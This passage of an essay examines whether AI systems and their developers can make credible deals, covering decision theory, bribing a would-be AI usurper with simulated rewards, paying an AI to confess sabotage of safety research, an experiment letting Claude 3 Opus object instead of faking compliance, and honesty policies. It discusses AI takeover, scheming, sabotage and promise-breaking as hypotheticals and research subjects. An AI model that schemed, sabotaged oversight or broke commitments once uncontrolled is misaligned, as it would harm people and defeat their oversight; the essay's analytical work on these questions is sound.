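*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the company to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. If she can't tell them apart, she should buy only when more than 80 per cent of the cars on offer work. But a dealer who notices that she can't tell will offer her a broken one, even if he is honest with mechanics. Persuading herself that she has no other option doesn't improve her chances.

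Computer programs can sometimes hold each other to a bargain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither informed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that play this game after reading each other's code. A program called FairBot stays silent if and only if it can prove that the other program will. Two FairBots always stay silent when they play each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Superintelligent systems might hold each other to promises in a similar way. People can't yet hold such a system to a promise this way, because they would have to work out how it would decide after it had become far more capable.

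Soares adds that people who understood a system that well wouldn't need the bargain, since they could use that understanding to build a system that shared their aims. This is a guess about engineering, not a result of decision theory. Checking one promise might be easier than giving a system good aims, but it would not be simple, because the company would also have to check that the system understood "half for people" as people do.

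### Asking for less

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees with Soares that decision theory won't get people a large share, but he thinks Soares fails to rule out a tiny one. In his view, a misaligned AI system is somewhat likely to spend at least a small fraction of its resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what existing people want. Even that could be a great deal if the system controlled many galaxies.

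The formula makes a tiny share look easy to secure. For a millionth of the gains, the company would need to be only about a millionth more likely to release a system that would hand over that share than one that wouldn't. Soares considers a much smaller share, a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. He thinks a superintelligence could become confident that the company's decision hadn't depended on the AI's intentions even to that extent. It could study the people involved and see that they had never looked in the right place to learn those intentions. It would need about as much evidence as eighty coin tosses all landing heads.

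Greenblatt thinks Soares comes close to admitting that such a small gift is plausible. But Greenblatt doesn't claim it would make a takeover safe. A system willing to spare a little for people might still kill hundreds of millions of them while fighting for control.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a different source of reward. If people ever build a superintelligence that shares their aims, they could use it to simulate many societies in which an AI system has just seized power. If a simulated system commits to leave the people on Earth alone, before it is smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, the humans running the simulation give it ten real planets. Otherwise it can expect at most a server to run on.

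A system that seized power in reality could then not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in one. By sparing Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't. A system that values every planet equally should spare Earth if 10s > 1 − s, which means s is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

Soares objects to payments of this kind because our success or failure may already be nearly settled, leaving hardly any possible futures in which people survive to pay. He adds that survivors might not know what the AI systems in the other futures wanted, and might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that the system could consider how things might have gone from two hundred years ago, not just from today. He also says that people running a simulation could see what each system in it wanted, and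 that he would pay out of his own share, as he expects some others would.

He and Soares therefore disagree about how likely anyone is to reward the system, not about whether the company's release decision depended on the system's intentions. Under his proposal, the reward comes after the system has acted, so even a causal decision theorist might have reason to spare Earth. But the system would have the same reason if it had escaped and nobody had ever relied on it.

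### A system that values keeping its word

A system that cared enough about keeping promises would pay regardless of which decision theory it followed, just like a hitchhiker who hated breaking his word. It would pay even if the company had tossed a coin to decide whether to release it.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives an evolutionary argument against expecting an AI system to keep promises that no longer benefit it. A reputation for honesty is useful, but its benefits often come much later, and natural selection is bad at producing people who keep only the promises that will benefit them. A general dislike of cheating evolved more easily. An AI system could get the same benefits by working out when it needs a good reputation, and training it through repeated small adjustments to the numbers in a network is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Human honour isn't very reliable either. European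 powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

This argument is stronger evidence that AI systems could manage without honour than that developers can't train them to have it. Evolution had no examples of honourable conduct to copy, whereas developers have a great deal of human writing and can reward honesty directly. If Anyone Builds It accepts that weaker systems may keep deals as a result. But it predicts that this habit will break down as a system becomes much more capable, and says that a weaker system can't make promises on behalf of the stronger one it will become. Similarly, most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four. The predicted breakdown is hard to test in advance, because a system that still depends on people has other reasons to keep its word.

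Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tries to train them to be honest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported in January 2026 on a new "constitution" in which Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than many people expect each other to be. For example, Claude should not tell white lies, such as claiming to love a present it dislikes. One reason is that honesty is a core part of human ethics, and another is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them about the world and about the systems themselves. Because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seemed harmless in one conversation could damage trust in Claude well beyond that conversation.

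A system that met this standard would not falsely say that it intended to keep a bargain. But it could say so sincerely and change its mind later. Its need for people's trust gives it a reason to keep its word only while that need lasts, and a system that had escaped all control might no longer need their trust. An ethical commitment to keeping its word could outlast that need, if training had really produced one. The constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for but can't show whether it has succeeded.

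The constitution may matter more for what Anthropic owes. If a hospital deploys Claude because Anthropic has told the public how Claude should behave, Anthropic has helped induce that reliance. By the reasoning in the case about Esso's sales estimate, the hospital could fairly expect Anthropic to have taken reasonable care over any claims it made about how Claude actually behaves. This would be true whether or not Claude itself can have obligations.

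### When the system relies on the developer

If the company makes the offer, the roles are reversed, with the company as the hitchhiker and the system as the driver. Suppose the company suspects that one of its systems has been sabotaging safety research, and promises to spend $10,000 on whatever the system likes if the system admits this and hands over proof. If the system relies on the promise and does so, the company will have its proof before it has paid anything, just as the hitchhiker at the cash machine has already had the ride.

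Deals of this kind might appeal to a system that is unlikely to succeed in seizing power and expects a more capable one to replace it soon. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, argues that agents with no cooperative options are left with only uncooperative ones. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything it wants by force, and the company offers it something worth 3 per cent of that. It should accept if it thinks the company is more than one-third likely to keep its promise. If it thinks the likelihood is only a quarter, the company would have to offer more than 4 per cent. A company can therefore make up for distrust by offering more, though a wildly generous offer may look like a trick.

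Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, tested a deal in which the model Claude 3 Opus could object to tasks it didn't want to do instead of pretending to go along with them. In one version they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and that they donated the $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than letting Claude take its objection to Fish. So the experiment shows that an offer can change what a model does, but not that the model wanted to be paid.

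The formula also applies to the company's decision to pay. If AI systems can't tell companies that would pay from companies that wouldn't, they are equally likely to confess to either. A company that cares only about this one exchange then has no reason to pay, even under functional decision theory. But if it wants to make deals with later systems that can find out what it did, it has an ordinary reason to protect its reputation.

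It may also owe the payment because it promised to pay. On an assurance theory of promising, this might depend on whether the system can want to be assured of anything. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the simpler view that people should deal fairly with anything that can make an agreement with them. In 2024 some users got fuller answers from ChatGPT by promising it $2,000 they didn't intend to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this, although they think ChatGPT probably isn't sentient. If intelligent aliens made an agreement with us, we wouldn't want them to break it because we lacked some property they happened to value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to break its promises to people, but they don't think this entitles people to break theirs to AI systems first.

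### Why the system might not believe the offer

A system has good reason to doubt what a developer tells it. Potham (2026) points out in *Making Credible Deals With AI* that the developer controls the system's training data, the text it reads, and the results its tools return. The developer could fake the website of a foundation that is supposed to pay AI systems, or forge a signed contract. Potham suggests mechanisms such as holding the payment in escrow, but is unsure how well they would resist tampering.

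Developers have also given AI systems reason to expect deception, because they often test them in made-up situations. For example, they may give a system a fake opportunity to escape to see if it tries. A system that has learned about such tests may suspect that an offer of money for a confession is another test.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, the analyst Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies that would let developers keep most of these tests without ruining their credibility:

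- A developer should not lie to its systems about deals, or test them with fake offers that closely resemble real ones.
- It should choose a particular string of characters and never lie to a system when that string is present. To stop others misusing the string, it should filter it out of what users type.
- It should compensate systems that lose out by helping it, especially if it deceived them about the situation.

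The first policy rules out only a narrow class of experiments, and the second allows any experiment that leaves out the string. The third allows all experiments, but the developer must compensate for any losses. The developer could pay only so much, though. If a system gave up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world, no company could give it 80 per cent of the world's future resources in return.

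Finnveden applies the first policy to past experiments. He objects to part of a study of "sleeper agents" because the researchers did not follow through on an offer even when the model confessed. He praises Greenblatt and Fish for paying what they promised, but notes that their prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude. He would have added a warning that some of the background might be inaccurate and an assurance that the researchers would keep these particular promises.

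Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns the proposal into rules a company could adopt. It replaces the single string with a pair of tags that mark the beginning and end of any statement the system can trust. Only designated staff may use the tags. The company records every use, and a compliance officer reviews the records each quarter. False statements may not appear between the tags, with two exceptions. They may appear in the text a model first trains on, since that may include public discussions of the policy. The company may also test a model with tagged falsehoods if the model has to withstand every possible input, but it must first train that model not to trust the tags.

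The draft is more cautious about compensation. The company says it "intends" to compensate systems for harm they suffer by helping it, but can't yet make firm commitments. In the meantime, it will keep copies of deployed models so that it could compensate them later. Because this is an intention and not a promise, a system that relied on it would have a weaker complaint if the company changed its mind. Forethought has a good reason for this caution, since promising too much and then breaking its word would damage the trust that the policy is meant to create.

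Companies can make such policies more believable by publishing them, because breaking a public commitment would be embarrassing and future systems might train on years of public discussion about it, which would be hard to fake. Anthropic's constitution could have a similar effect. The Decoder reports that it includes specific commitments to Claude, and Anthropic hopes that future models will see it as an "honest and sincere attempt" to explain their situation and the company's motives. But a system could believe that a company had published a promise and still doubt that the company would keep it.

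The system would also have no legal remedy. Forethought points out that no laws protect AI systems from fraud, and an AI system can't argue promissory estoppel in court as the grower could. Salib proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, as corporations do. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks these rights would make deals easier to enforce but aren't strictly necessary. Meanwhile, a company could pay the money to trustees who had agreed to represent the system's interests, though the system would then have to trust the trustees more and the company less.

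### What the two sides can exchange

Even a system that believed the offer might be right to refuse it. If it confesses, the company may retrain it or stop using it, and $10,000 may not make up for that. A company may also be unable to offer what the system wants most. For example, the company can pay for computing time but has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future.

It may be unclear who has accepted the deal. Transformer asks whether a company that negotiates with a model is dealing with one conversation or with every copy of the model. If one copy agrees to stop sabotaging research, another that doesn't know about the agreement may carry on. The company could tell the second copy what the first agreed to, but the second would again have to decide whether to believe it.

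Payment can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If a company offers an AI system $5,000 for each piece of evidence that the system has been scheming against it, the system may scheme more to have evidence to sell.

These problems are smaller if each side can quickly check what it is getting. Suppose a system shows its developer a flaw that it deliberately left in some code. The developer can confirm the flaw and immediately give the system computing time in return, which the system uses the same day. Neither has to rely on the other for long. But the developer would also like to trade for a promise that the system will never try to seize power, which can't be checked when the promise is made. The developer would have to reward the system in advance and rely on a forecast of what the system will do, or delay the reward and ask the system to rely on a forecast of what the developer will do.
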